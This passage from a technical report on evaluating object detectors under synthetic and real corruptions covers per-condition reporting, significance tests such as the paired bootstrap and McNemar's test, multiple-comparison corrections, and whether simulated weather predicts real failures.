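A buyer also needs the number of images and objects, an interval for the sampling error, and the severity in physical units, none of which are among the five items. Vinaykumar and Kamasani publish the counts and, for every condition, an interval for recall. But they state severity in physical units for only three of their nine corruptions. They express low light as exposure loss, and smoke and dust as optical depth, which describes how much light a haze blocks. For the other six, a buyer has to rely on image statistics,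 such as contrast, or on software settings.

### A report for two conditions

The table below shows such a report for Faster R-CNN in two conditions, glare and night. The glare results come from Vinaykumar and Kamasani, and the night results come from Mahin and colleagues, who trained their own version of the detector. Values in brackets are for clear images. The recall, precision and mAP50 at night are unweighted means over the four classes.

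| Item | Strong glare on water | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | drone images (SARD) with simulated glare | real street scenes (ACDC) |
| Severity | about 19% of the image saturated | no light level given |
| Number of images | 862 | 487 |
| Number of objects | 1,097 people | 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses, 22 trucks |
| Confidence threshold | 0.96 | not given |
| Recall | 0.629 (0.879) | 0.432 (0.636) |
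| 95% interval for recall | 0.599 to 0.661 | not given |
| Precision | 0.513 (0.967) | 0.193 (0.422) |
| False alarms per image | 0.76 (0.04) | about 15 |
| mAP50 | 0.609 (0.896) | 0.278 (0.559) |
| Worst class by AP50 | person is the only class | bus: AP50 0.102, recall 0.246 |

The glare column is nearly complete. Its main weakness is that the researchers measured severity on 20 HERIDAL images and not on SARD. A full report would also include recall by object size, which they provide in their data release.

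The night column has larger gaps. It doesn't give the threshold, so a buyer can't reproduce the recall or tell whether the 15 false alarms per image come from the darkness or from a very low threshold. The low precision on clear days suggests that the threshold was low. The clear images also come from a different dataset, BDD100K, which may explain some of the decline.

The averaging method matters in this column too. The mean recall over the four classes is 0.432, but the detector found 59% of all objects, because most of them were cars and it found 69% of those. It found only 39% of the people. Buses have the lowest AP50, but a carmaker would probably care most about the recall for people, so the report should always include that recall too.

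### Length, selective quotation and cost

A full table has 280 numbers for a single detector on one dataset, ten for each of 28 conditions, and no rescue coordinator will study them before a flight. Instead of averaging the results, a developer can give the coordinator only the most urgent ones. For YOLOv11 on SARD, these fit into one sentence: the detector finds fewer than one person in ten in the strongest dust, in the strongest firelit haze, and in low light beyond the mildest level. The engineer who chooses the detector still needs the whole table. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a recent format for reporting AI evaluations, also presents results differently to different types of reader.

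A long table also gives a seller more numbers to choose from. The seller could quote YOLOv11's recall of 0.855 in the strongest rain and leave out its recall of zero in low light. Reporting only averages would not solve this, since a seller can also choose a favourable average.

A better remedy is to settle the choices in advance. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) explains that an evaluator's choices affect the results, and asks evaluators to document the choices and the reasons for them. For a detector, these include the conditions, their severities, the threshold and the rule for matching boxes to objects. A buyer can fix all of them before any test and require the result for every condition to be reported, even if it is poor. The grape study similarly named AP for small objects as its main measure before the experiment, which makes its significant result more credible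 than one picked from many afterwards.

Buyers can also check a seller's numbers themselves. The software behind *AegisBench* is public and produces the same corrupted images on every computer, so anyone with access to the detector and the original datasets can repeat a test. Because the tests are public, a seller can also train a detector on the same corruptions. A buyer should keep some test images private to guard against this.

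Testing a detector under many conditions takes modest computing resources. Dooley and colleagues spent $17,507.55 on their audit of six face detectors, or about $230 for each of the 76 versions of their set of 66,662 photos. A buyer testing one service on a few thousand photos would pay far less. Vinaykumar and Kamasani needed only one consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory, even to train the detectors. Taylor and colleagues ran YOLOv8x on a laptop with a 4 GB card at about 0.16 seconds per image. At that speed, running one detector on all 28 versions of SARD's test images would take a little over an hour.

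Real images of bad weather are harder to obtain, because someone has to take them and draw the boxes by hand. Mahin and colleagues had 490 real images of fog, which contained 2,134 cars but only 23 buses, so missing one more bus lowers recall for buses by more than four percentage points.

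## How can one tell whether a per-condition difference is real?

Two detectors can score differently in one condition just because of which images happened to be in the test set, or because of chance in training. Evaluators can check the effect of the test images by resampling them many times and seeing how much the difference varies. They can see the effect of chance in training only by retraining the detectors.

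On the SARD drone images, Faster R-CNN's lead over YOLOv11 in firelit haze is far too large to be due to chance in which images were tested. Some of YOLOv11's smaller leads under other corruptions are harder to confirm, because the published recalls don't show which people each detector found.

### Why AP has no simple margin of error

The margin of error of an ordinary mean depends on the spread of the values being averaged. If *n* independent values have a standard deviation *s*, the standard error of their mean is *s*/√*n*, and the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval.

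This formula doesn't work for AP, because AP isn't a mean of scores for single images. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues (2013) point out in *Assessing the Significance of Performance Differences on the PASCAL VOC Challenges* that AP is computed from all of the images together.

The detector in the earlier example returns five boxes for four pedestrians (correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong) and has an AP of 0.69. Suppose its first wrong box is in a picture of an empty street. Removing that picture would raise the AP by 0.06, to 0.75, yet the picture has no AP of its own because it contains no pedestrians.

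### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap avoids the need for a formula. It treats the test set as a stand-in for all similar images, draws many new test sets from it and computes the whole AP again for each. To compare two detectors, evaluators use a paired version:

1. Run both detectors on the same *n* images with exactly the same damage. Fog and noise patterns are random, so the random seed that generates them must be the same for both detectors. Vinaykumar and Kamasani derive the seed from the image, the corruption and the severity, which guarantees this.
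2. Save every box with its confidence score and whether it is correct.
3. Draw *n* images at random with replacement. Some images come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all. Each drawn image brings all its objects and boxes with it.
4. Compute both APs on this draw and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 10,000.
6. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval for the difference.

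If the interval excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. The detectors run only once, so the repetitions take little computation.

Everingham and colleagues applied this method to the 2012 entries in PASCAL VOC, an annual object recognition competition. For many classes, they could not distinguish the best detector from the runner-up. The organisers of the ImageNet competition later resampled their test images in a similar way.

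Pairing matters because a draw with harder images lowers both detectors' scores. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two detectors are equally good. In the 2012 results for potted plants, the 95% interval for AP was 20.1 to 25.6 for the best detector and 15.8 to 20.5 for the second best. These intervals overlap slightly, but the best detector came first in at least 97.5% of the draws.

### McNemar's test on 1,097 people

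A simpler test is available for recall at a fixed threshold, where each person is either found or missed. Let *b* be the number of people whom only detector A finds, and *c* the number whom only detector B finds. People whom both find or both miss don't help to decide which detector is better. If the detectors were equally good, each of the *b* + *c* remaining people would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. McNemar's test compares the result with that expectation:

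$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

In the strongest firelit haze on SARD, Faster R-CNN found about 447 of the 1,097 people and YOLOv11 found 109, so *b* − *c* is 338. The sum *b* + *c* can only be bounded, because the paper doesn't report how many people both detectors found. If Faster R-CNN found everyone YOLOv11 found, the sum is 338 and *z* is 18.4. If the two detectors found no one in common, the sum is 556 and *z* is 14.3. In either case, the lead is far too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

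For glare, by contrast, the significance of the difference depends on how many of the same people both detectors found. Faster R-CNN found 690 people and YOLOv11 found 731, a difference of 41. With the largest possible overlap, *z* is 6.4, but with the smallest it is only 1.5, and chance alone would produce a larger difference about 14% of the time. YOLOv11's lead is significant if the detectors share at least 492 people. If their successes were unrelated, they would share about 460, which is slightly too few, but the true number is probably higher because detectors tend to miss the same hard cases.

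The next table gives these limits for all nine corruptions at the highest severity, without the sign of *z*. The counts were calculated from the rounded recalls, so some may be off by one.

| Corruption | Found by Faster R-CNN | Found by YOLOv11 | Smallest possible *z* | Largest possible *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firelit haze | 447 | 109 | 14.3 | 18.4 |
| Dust | 176 | 64 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Rain | 853 | 938 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
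| Smoke | 332 | 429 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Motion blur | 437 | 524 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Glare on water | 690 | 731 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| Muddy water | 197 | 210 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Standing water | 536 | 543 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Low light | 0 | 0 | none | none |

For glare, muddy water and standing water, the totals alone can't show whether the differences are real. Evaluators should therefore record which objects each detector found. Vinaykumar and Kamasani archived the raw predictions for every condition, so they could compute the exact values.

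### Very small counts

The formula for *z* is an approximation that works badly when *b* + *c* is small. The exact version of the test uses coin-toss probabilities directly:

$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the detectors were equally good.

In the mildest motion blur on HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN found five people and RT-DETR found one. If Faster R-CNN also found the person RT-DETR found, *b* is 4 and *c* is 0, so *p* is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. That is the chance of four fair coin flips all landing the same way, so it is not strong evidence of a real difference. Yet a bootstrap over the 337 people would give a p-value of about 0.04, because nearly every resample includes at least one of the four. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, warns of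 this error and uses the exact test for its yes-or-no results. In half of its comparisons, *b* + *c* was 18 or less.

The exact test is slightly too cautious. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated comparisons in which a test should detect a real difference 80% of the time. The ordinary McNemar test and the paired bootstrap detected it 79% of the time, and the exact test about three percentage points less often. When the detectors disagree on hundreds of people, the choice between these tests hardly matters.

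The number of people matters more. If two detectors disagree about a quarter of the people, a test needs nearly 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 in recall. For a difference of 0.10, about 190 are enough.

### People in one image or one video

McNemar's test assumes that the result for each person is independent of the others. But people in the same picture share the same light, background and distance from the camera, so a detector often finds or misses them together.

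One can estimate this effect for HERIDAL, where an image contains more than three people on average. If all 337 people were independent, the standard error of Faster R-CNN's recall on clean images would be 0.024. Vinaykumar and Kamasani computed their published interval by resampling whole images, and it implies a standard error of about 0.042. By this measure, the 337 people provide only as much evidence as 107 independent ones.

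On SARD, with 1.3 people per image, the two standard errors are almost the same. But SARD's images are frames from drone videos, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Resampling single images treats these near-copies as independent, so the published intervals for SARD are probably too narrow.

If people appear in groups of *m* similar views and the results within a group have a correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

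$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If each person in SARD appeared in ten frames that always gave the same result, the variance would be ten times as large and every *z* would shrink to about a third of its value. Faster R-CNN's lead in firelit haze would still have a *z* of at least 4.5, but YOLOv11's lead in smoke could have a *z* as low as 1.1. The firelit result would lose its significance only if the 1,097 people were equivalent to only about 20 independent ones.

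The remedy is to draw whole videos, with all their frames, in step 3 of the bootstrap. This requires a record of which video each frame came from and a reasonable number of videos, since a handful isn't enough to estimate how much videos differ. Vinaykumar and Kamasani grouped SARD's images by part of the filename when they divided them into training and test sets. However, unrelated frames can share that part, so resampling these groups might not solve the problem.

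### Does the gap vary between corruptions?

If a detector's lead is significant in one condition but not in another, that does not show that the two leads differ. Suppose detector A leads detector B by 0.05 in fog and by 0.03 in rain, each with a standard error of 0.02. Only the lead in fog is significant. But the difference between the leads is 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.03 if the two results are independent, so it could easily be chance.

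The right test compares the gap between two detectors in one condition with their gap in another. In the strongest firelit haze, Faster R-CNN's recall is 0.308 higher than YOLOv11's, and in smoke it is 0.088 lower, so the gap changes by 0.396. The standard error of that change can't exceed the sum of the standard errors of the four recalls, which is 0.058 based on the published intervals. The change is therefore at least about 6.8 standard errors.

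A single test can cover all the corruptions at once. With *k* corruptions, let *d* with index *c* be the gap under corruption *c*, and measure how widely the gaps are spread:

$$V=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\left(d_c-\bar d\right)^2$$

Chance alone also produces some spread, and the bootstrap estimates how much. In each repetition, the evaluator draws one set of images, uses it for every corruption and computes all the gaps again. The evaluator then subtracts the original gap from each new one, which leaves only the chance variation, and computes *V* from the results. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which this *V* is at least as large as the observed *V*.

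For the nine corruptions on SARD at the highest severity, the observed *V* is 0.126. The published intervals suggest that chance alone would produce a *V* of about 0.003 if the two detectors' errors were unrelated, and less if both tended to miss the same people. So the gap between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11 clearly varies with the corruption.

Some variation in the gap between two detectors is inevitable, because the gap must be zero wherever neither detector finds anyone. A buyer should look above all for gaps that change sign, meaning that one detector reliably leads in one condition and the other reliably leads in another. On SARD, Faster R-CNN reliably leads in firelit haze and dust. YOLOv11 reliably leads in rain, smoke and motion blur, unless near-identical frames have made the evidence look much stronger than it is.

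### Many comparisons

A benchmark with 15 corruptions allows 15 comparisons between two detectors. At the 5% level, each has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm if there is no true difference. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{15}=0.54$$

A researcher who tests two identical detectors in this way and reports only the most striking condition will therefore report a significant difference more than half the time. Tests on the same images are usually correlated, which tends to lower that probability somewhat.

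The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.0033. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related.

Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and finds more real differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/15, the second with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Suppose the three smallest are 0.0010, 0.0035 and 0.0200. With Bonferroni's correction, only 0.0010 is significant, because the limit for every test is about 0.0033. With Holm's, 0.0035 is also significant, because the limit for the second test is about 0.0036, but 0.0200 exceeds the third limit. There is no good reason to prefer Bonferroni's correction for a plain list of tests, although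 it is easier to turn into confidence intervals.

With nine corruptions on SARD, the Bonferroni limit is a *z* of 2.77. The leads in firelit haze, dust, rain, smoke and motion blur exceed it at every possible overlap, though motion blur only barely does. The lead in standing water doesn't reach it at any possible overlap.

The largest of many gaps is also likely to be an overestimate. If two detectors are equally good in 15 conditions and each gap has a standard error of 0.02, either detector's largest lead over the other will average about 0.035. When someone picks out a gap because it is large, measuring it again on new images gives a fairer estimate.

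These corrections make a test less likely to detect a real weakness, so they suit claims of superiority better than searches for dangerous failures. An engineer who sees signs that a detector misses cyclists in fog should investigate them even if the p-value of 0.02 is above the Holm limit of 0.004.

### When every p-value prints as zero

In their audit of face detectors, Dooley and colleagues published p-values for every pair of systems on each dataset. Of these 60 p-values, 59 are printed as 0, and the other is 0.071, for MogFace and Microsoft on CCD. They also compared every pair of corruptions within each system and dataset, and only about 30 of those 2,520 p-values are above 0.05. For Amazon's service on Adience, for example, the p-value is 0.779 for glass blur against motion blur and 0.099 for Gaussian noise against shot noise.

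A printed 0 means the p-value was too small to show in the number of decimals used. The p-values are small mainly because the audit was so large. Each system processed more than 1.1 million damaged copies of the Adience photos. If the test treats them all as separate observations, a difference would be significant even if one system had the better score in only about 50.1% of random pairs. More than half of the p-values above 0.05 come from MIAP, which has the fewest photos.

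With this much data, the size of a difference is more informative than its significance. The tables would show the same p-value of 0 for a gap that no customer would notice and for one that makes a service useless in snow. The odds ratios in the 2021 paper on the same photos are more helpful because they measure the size of a difference.

The choice of test is also questionable. Dooley and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the scores of two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It assumes that the groups are independent, which is reasonable for comparing photos of older and younger people, since they are different people. But all six systems processed the same photos, and all 15 corruptions were applied to those same photos. The test ignores this pairing, which usually makes it less sensitive. It also apparently counts the many damaged copies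 of a photo as independent, which makes it too sensitive. A paired bootstrap that draws whole photos, each with all its copies, would fix both problems.

The paper is unclear about how it corrected for its many comparisons. The text refers to Holm's correction, but the table captions refer to Bonferroni's. A Bonferroni-corrected p-value is the original p-value multiplied by the number of tests, with a maximum of 1. Each table compares 105 pairs of corruptions, so every original value above 0.0095 would appear as 1. None of the 2,520 values is 1, so the tables may not include this correction. Most of the conclusions would hold under any correction, but a difference with a p-value such as 0.047, the value for JPEG compression against motion blur with TinaFace on Adience, might no longer be significant.

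### What zero out of 337 means

In the most severe low-light condition, none of the three drone detectors found any of HERIDAL's 337 people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani report a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.000 for each detector. They note that the method must produce this interval, since every redrawn set of images contains only misses.

A detector that misses all *n* people may still have a true recall above zero. If its recall is *r* and people are independent, the probability of missing everyone is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on *r* of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. The limit is 0.9% for HERIDAL's 337 people, with a two-sided 95% interval from 0 to 1.1%, and 0.3% for SARD's 1,097 people. These limits should be somewhat higher because the people are not independent. If each of HERIDAL's 101 images counts as one observation, the limit is 3%.

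A recall of 1% or even 3% would be as useless to a rescue team as zero, so the conclusion about low light still holds. The rule matters much more when the zero is a count of misses. A detector that misses none of 100 pedestrians in fog may still miss up to 3% of pedestrians in fog in the long run. A tester would need about 3,000 independent pedestrians, with no misses, to show that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000, and few collections of real fog images could provide that many.

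### Another training run

All these tests account for the choice of test images but treat the trained detectors as fixed. Training starts from partly random values and processes the images in random order, so the same training procedure produces a slightly different detector each time.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 three times on SARD with different random seeds and chose a threshold for each version by the same rule:

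| Seed | Threshold | Recall on clean images | Recall in the mildest low light | 95% interval in low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.30 | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.157 to 0.212 |
| 42 | 0.35 | 0.874 | 0.200 | 0.170 to 0.229 |
| 123 | 0.30 | 0.885 | 0.234 | 0.207 to 0.265 |

The recall for seed 123 lies outside the interval for seed 17. That interval is still valid for the detector trained with seed 17, but it does not predict the recall of the next training run.

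One type of detector's small lead over another can disappear for this reason. On clean images, YOLOv11 led the other two detectors by at most 0.012 in the main results, but with seed 42 it would have come last.

Faster R-CNN's lead in the mildest low light is more likely to be real. It found 41.9% of the people, compared with an average of 20.6% across three training runs of YOLOv11. With only three runs, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth is wide, from about 8% to 33%, but Faster R-CNN's result is still well above it. However, the researchers trained Faster R-CNN only once, and that run may have been lucky. They didn't report recall in firelit haze for the extra seeds, so they have ruled out chance in the test images as the cause of that gap, but not chance in training.

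To compare two training methods properly, researchers have to train both many times. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) does this with 50 seeds. For each seed *s*, both methods use the same division of the data into training and test sets, and *D* is the difference between their scores. A paired t-test then compares the average difference with its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar D}{s_D/\sqrt{50}}$$

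where *s* with index *D* is the standard deviation of the 50 differences.

A buyer who will install one finished detector doesn't need this test, because that exact detector will run. But if the supplier later retrains it for an update, the old results no longer apply, even if the training procedure is unchanged.

### Showing that a detector is no worse

Buyers often want to know whether a cheaper or faster detector is good enough to replace another. Finding no significant difference between the two does not show that it is, because small tests rarely find significant differences. Suppose one detector finds 12 of 20 people in fog, and another finds eight of those 12 and no others. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.125, although the second detector misses four more of the 20 people. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, a supplier could improve its chance of passing by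 testing on fewer images.

A non-inferiority test assumes that the new detector is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. Before the test, the buyer sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable loss of recall. The new detector passes only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes any loss as large as the margin or larger. A small test gives a wide interval and is therefore harder to pass.

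The results for standing water on SARD can serve as an example. Faster R-CNN found 536 people and YOLOv11 found 543, so Faster R-CNN's recall is lower by 0.006. Suppose that both found 400 of the same people. Then *b* is 136 and *c* is 143, and the standard error of the difference in recall is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}=\frac{\sqrt{279}}{1097}=0.015$$

The 95% interval runs from −0.036 to +0.023. With a margin of 0.05, Faster R-CNN is non-inferior to YOLOv11 in standing water. With a margin of 0.03, the result does not establish non-inferiority, because the loss could be as large as 0.036. The ordinary McNemar test would give the same *z* of 0.4 for both margins.

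The margin has to be based on the consequences of missing an object. It also has to be chosen before seeing the interval, because almost any detector can pass with a wide enough margin.

If a buyer requires the new detector to be non-inferior in every condition, no Bonferroni or Holm correction is needed, because the detector has to pass all the tests and one lucky pass isn't enough for approval. But a good detector may fail at least one test by bad luck. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of 15 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is only 3.5%. The buyer therefore needs enough images in each condition to make a wrong failure very unlikely.

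## Do synthetic corruptions predict failures in real weather and darkness?

Synthetic corruptions only partly predict failures in real weather and darkness. Detectors do badly in both real and simulated darkness, and models that handle synthetic corruptions well tend to handle real bad weather well. But synthetic scores are a poor guide to how much performance a detector will lose in real rain or fog, and they can rank two detectors in the wrong order for real conditions. Much of the evidence is indirect, because the most direct comparison of synthetic and real conditions did not test detectors, and the tests of detectors compared different scenes.

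### What software leaves out

A corruption benchmark changes one property of a picture and keeps the scene the same, so researchers can trace a lost detection to the fog or the noise. Real weather changes the scene too. In rain, people put up umbrellas, wet roads reflect headlights and drops stick to the lens. At dusk, a camera with automatic exposure keeps its shutter open longer or amplifies the signal, so a real night picture is often blurred and noisy as well as dark. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not simulate such combinations or fit their severity levels to measurements from real disasters.

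*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for building a benchmark without synthetic images. Software can't easily give objects new poses or shapes, and it adds noise and artefacts that natural pictures don't have.

Different programs also simulate the same weather differently. Becker and colleagues measured the fog in ImageNet-C and the fog in another collection that simulates camera faults. At level 3, the structural similarity between clean and foggy images was 0.81 for ImageNet-C and 0.44 for the other collection. Photographs of real fog can't be measured this way because they have no clean copy for comparison.

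Tests on real photographs have the opposite weakness, since the streets and traffic usually change along with the weather.

### Do the same models do well on both?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested semantic segmentation models, which give every pixel a class such as "road" or "person". All the models were trained on the clear street scenes of Cityscapes. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 usual synthetic corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. They then calculated the correlation between the models' scores on the synthetic and real images.

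The last column below is the squared correlation, the share of variation in the real scores that a straight-line prediction from the synthetic scores accounts for.

| Synthetic damage | Real condition | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
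| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every type of corruption. For fog and night, the synthetic scores barely help identify the best model.

The two weak results have plausible causes. The brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so it imitates night poorly. The ImageNet-C fog ignores distance when it adds haze, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. Synthetic frost predicted the scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did, but this may be luck. The 15 corruptions and four real conditions make 60 pairs, so a few mismatched ones are likely to correlate highly by chance.

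A high correlation does not measure the size of the loss. If every model lost 10 points in synthetic snow and 40 points in real snow, the correlation between the two sets of scores would still be 1. Part of the 0.759 probably reflects general quality, since a model that is better on clean images tends to be better on damaged ones of any kind. A stricter test would be whether synthetic scores predict real ones better than clean scores do.

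*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports largely the same analysis and lists it among its main findings, but the evidence comes only from segmentation models. The benchmark tests its 61 detectors only on synthetic corruptions. It compares the 15 usual corruptions with a newer family that accounts for scene depth, and finds that the detectors' average scores under the two are strongly correlated. The paper therefore advises developers that the older family, which takes less computation, is usually enough for comparing detectors. Yet the near-total failures in fog and motion blur appeared under the newer family, so a developer who followed this advice could rank the detectors correctly without discovering that they all fail in fog.

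### Real streets in rain, snow and darkness

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on real driving images from BDD100K. They trained some models only on images from clear weather and others only on images taken by day. As in their other experiments, they trained on ordinary images, stylized images or both. They used 725 images in each of the clear, rainy and snowy test sets, because AP tends to fall as a test set grows.

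| Training images | Clear (AP) | Rain (AP) | Snow (AP) | Day (AP) | Night (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.8 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| Stylized | 20.9 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| Both | 27.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |

With ordinary training, the detector kept 99.3% of its AP in rain, 84.9% in snow and 71.7% at night. On the corrupted Cityscapes images, the same type of detector kept an average of only 33.4%. The rain result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in a downpour, because many of the images labelled "rainy" show only wet roads. There were only 13 foggy images, too few to test real fog.

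The synthetic benchmark correctly predicted that training on both kinds of image would help, but it greatly overstated the benefit. This training raised the average score by 41% on corrupted Cityscapes images, while on the real images it raised AP by 1.4% in rain, 2.5% in snow and 4.7% at night. The gain in rain is only 0.4 AP points, which could easily come from the choice of test images or from chance in training.

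The synthetic benchmark ranked the other two models in the wrong order. The stylized model had the higher average on corrupted Cityscapes images, but the ordinary model led on the real images by 6.6 points in rain, 4.9 in snow and 4.7 at night. The likely reason is that the real weather was mild, so the ordinary model kept most of the large lead it has on clear images, while the synthetic average includes many conditions severe enough to eliminate that lead. The results in simulated fog followed the same pattern.

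Detectors also performed poorly at night in more recent tests. In Mahin and colleagues' tests on ACDC, Faster R-CNN kept about 50% of its clear-day mAP50 at night. The published averages imply that it kept about 90% on average in fog, rain and snow.

Many other recent papers report results by condition on the driving benchmark used for the *GIFT* and *RT-SDGOD* figures. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) improves on its baseline there by 9.3 to 17.7 points, depending on the condition. *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) describes darkness combined with heavy rain as the hardest shift. Software produced the rain and some of the fog in this benchmark, so these results can't show how well simulation matches reality.

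### Weather photographs from the internet

COCO-O contains 6,782 pictures that Mao and colleagues found through internet searches, with boxes for COCO's 80 classes. Only one of its six groups shows bad weather, with 961 photographs of rain, snow and fog but no separate score for each kind of weather. The other five contain paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos, and handmade objects such as toys and origami.

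In *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024) later tested three detectors that look for whatever a user names. The next table combines their results with two from the original paper. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because Chhipa and colleagues gave the detectors a list of the classes present in each picture.

| Detector | Weather (AP) | Paintings | Handmade | Cartoons | Tattoos | Sketches | Average |
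|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 25.1 | 23.3 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 16.4 |
| DETR | 30.0 | 23.9 | 15.7 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| OWL-ViT | 19.5 | 24.5 | 12.3 | 17.2 | 7.7 | 14.6 | 16.0 |
| YOLO-World | 37.9 | 36.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 10.1 | 15.0 | 23.4 |
| Grounding DINO | 33.7 | 42.3 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 41.1 | 44.9 | 41.5 |

Average scores can hide failures on real images too. Grounding DINO leads YOLO-World by 18 points on average but trails it by 4.2 in bad weather. Its lead comes from images of artworks, toys and tattoos, which matter little to a carmaker.

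DETR, an early transformer-based detector, is a similar case. Mao and colleagues conclude that transformer-based detectors generalise worst, based on "effective robustness", the average over the six groups minus 0.45 times the clean COCO score. DETR gets −1.8 and Faster R-CNN −0.4. But in the weather photographs, DETR keeps 71% of its clean score and Faster R-CNN 67%, so DETR is no more fragile there. The average still appears in safety research. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), which tries to recognise when a detector has missed a person, uses all six groups as test conditions.

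Chhipa and colleagues also tested their three detectors on COCO images with synthetic corruptions, so their results can show whether synthetic weather would have predicted how the detectors ranked in real weather. The next table gives YOLO-World's lead over Grounding DINO in AP points. A negative number means Grounding DINO is ahead.

| Synthetic weather | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
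|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | +0.5 | −6.8 | −6.4 | −7.7 | −6.5 |
| Frost | +4.3 | −4.8 | −5.9 | −6.3 | −7.2 |
| Fog | +5.9 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −2.3 |

The average over all 15 synthetic conditions predicts the wrong winner, with Grounding DINO ahead by 3.1 points, but severity 1 alone predicts the right one. This matches the BDD100K results, where the real weather was also milder than most of the synthetic conditions.

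Comparing the real and synthetic results requires caution because the pictures show different scenes, and the objects in the weather photographs may be easier for YOLO-World to detect. The study also takes Grounding DINO's clean score of 48.4 from an earlier paper, but measures only 26.1 under the mildest brightening, which should do almost no harm. Grounding DINO's clean score under the study's own conditions was probably much lower than 48.4, so one can't calculate how much of it the model keeps in real weather.

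### Two people out of 759

Vinaykumar and Kamasani checked their low-light result on real night images from VisDrone, a collection of drone pictures of cities. They took the 300 darkest images from one of its test sets and confirmed by eye that each showed dusk or night. Then they ran the YOLOv11 detector they had trained on SARD, without changing its threshold. It found 2 of the 759 people. If each person counts as an independent trial, its true recall on such images is at most about 1%.

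This is close to its results on SARD in simulated low light beyond the mildest level. But darkness may not be the main cause of the failure on VisDrone. SARD shows actors in open country, while VisDrone shows pedestrians in lit streets, at different sizes and from different angles. A daytime test on the same streets would separate the effect of darkness from the effect of these differences. If the detector found 400 of 759 people by day, darkness would explain most of the failure. If it found only ten, the detector would be unsuited to these streets at any hour, and we could learn almost nothing about darkness from the night result. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not run this control but name it as the first check to add.

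Additional training on darkened images helped YOLOv11 in simulated darkness but hardly at all on the VisDrone images, which suggests that simulated and real night differ.

It is also unclear which part of the simulation causes the detectors to fail. The low-light corruption lowers brightness, adds sensor noise and shifts the colours toward blue. If noise causes most of the failures, a camera with a larger sensor might avoid much of the problem, but sensor noise would matter less if the cause is low brightness. The researchers propose testing each part separately at the same average brightness.

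The check covered only one detector, so it provides no evidence on whether Faster R-CNN's large advantage in mild simulated darkness also holds on real evenings.

### Blur and rain depend on the size of the target

A corruption that affects two synthetic datasets differently is unlikely to predict how detectors perform in the field. Most of the drone corruptions affect HERIDAL and SARD similarly. Averaged over each disaster family, the share of recall lost to flood, wildfire and earthquake effects differs between the two datasets by at most 7 percentage points for every detector. Under storm effects, however, detectors lose 78% to 87% of their recall on HERIDAL but only 40% to 44% on SARD.

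Rain and motion blur cause this difference, probably because the program scales them to the image rather than to the people in it. The strongest blur is about one to three times the size of most people in HERIDAL, but only a sixth to a half the size of most people in SARD. Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not repeated the test with blur scaled to the people, so they don't attribute the difference to the height of the camera.

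A drone operator can work out how much blur to expect. For a camera pointing straight down from a steadily moving drone, the length of the blur in pixels is

$$L=\frac{v\,t}{g}$$

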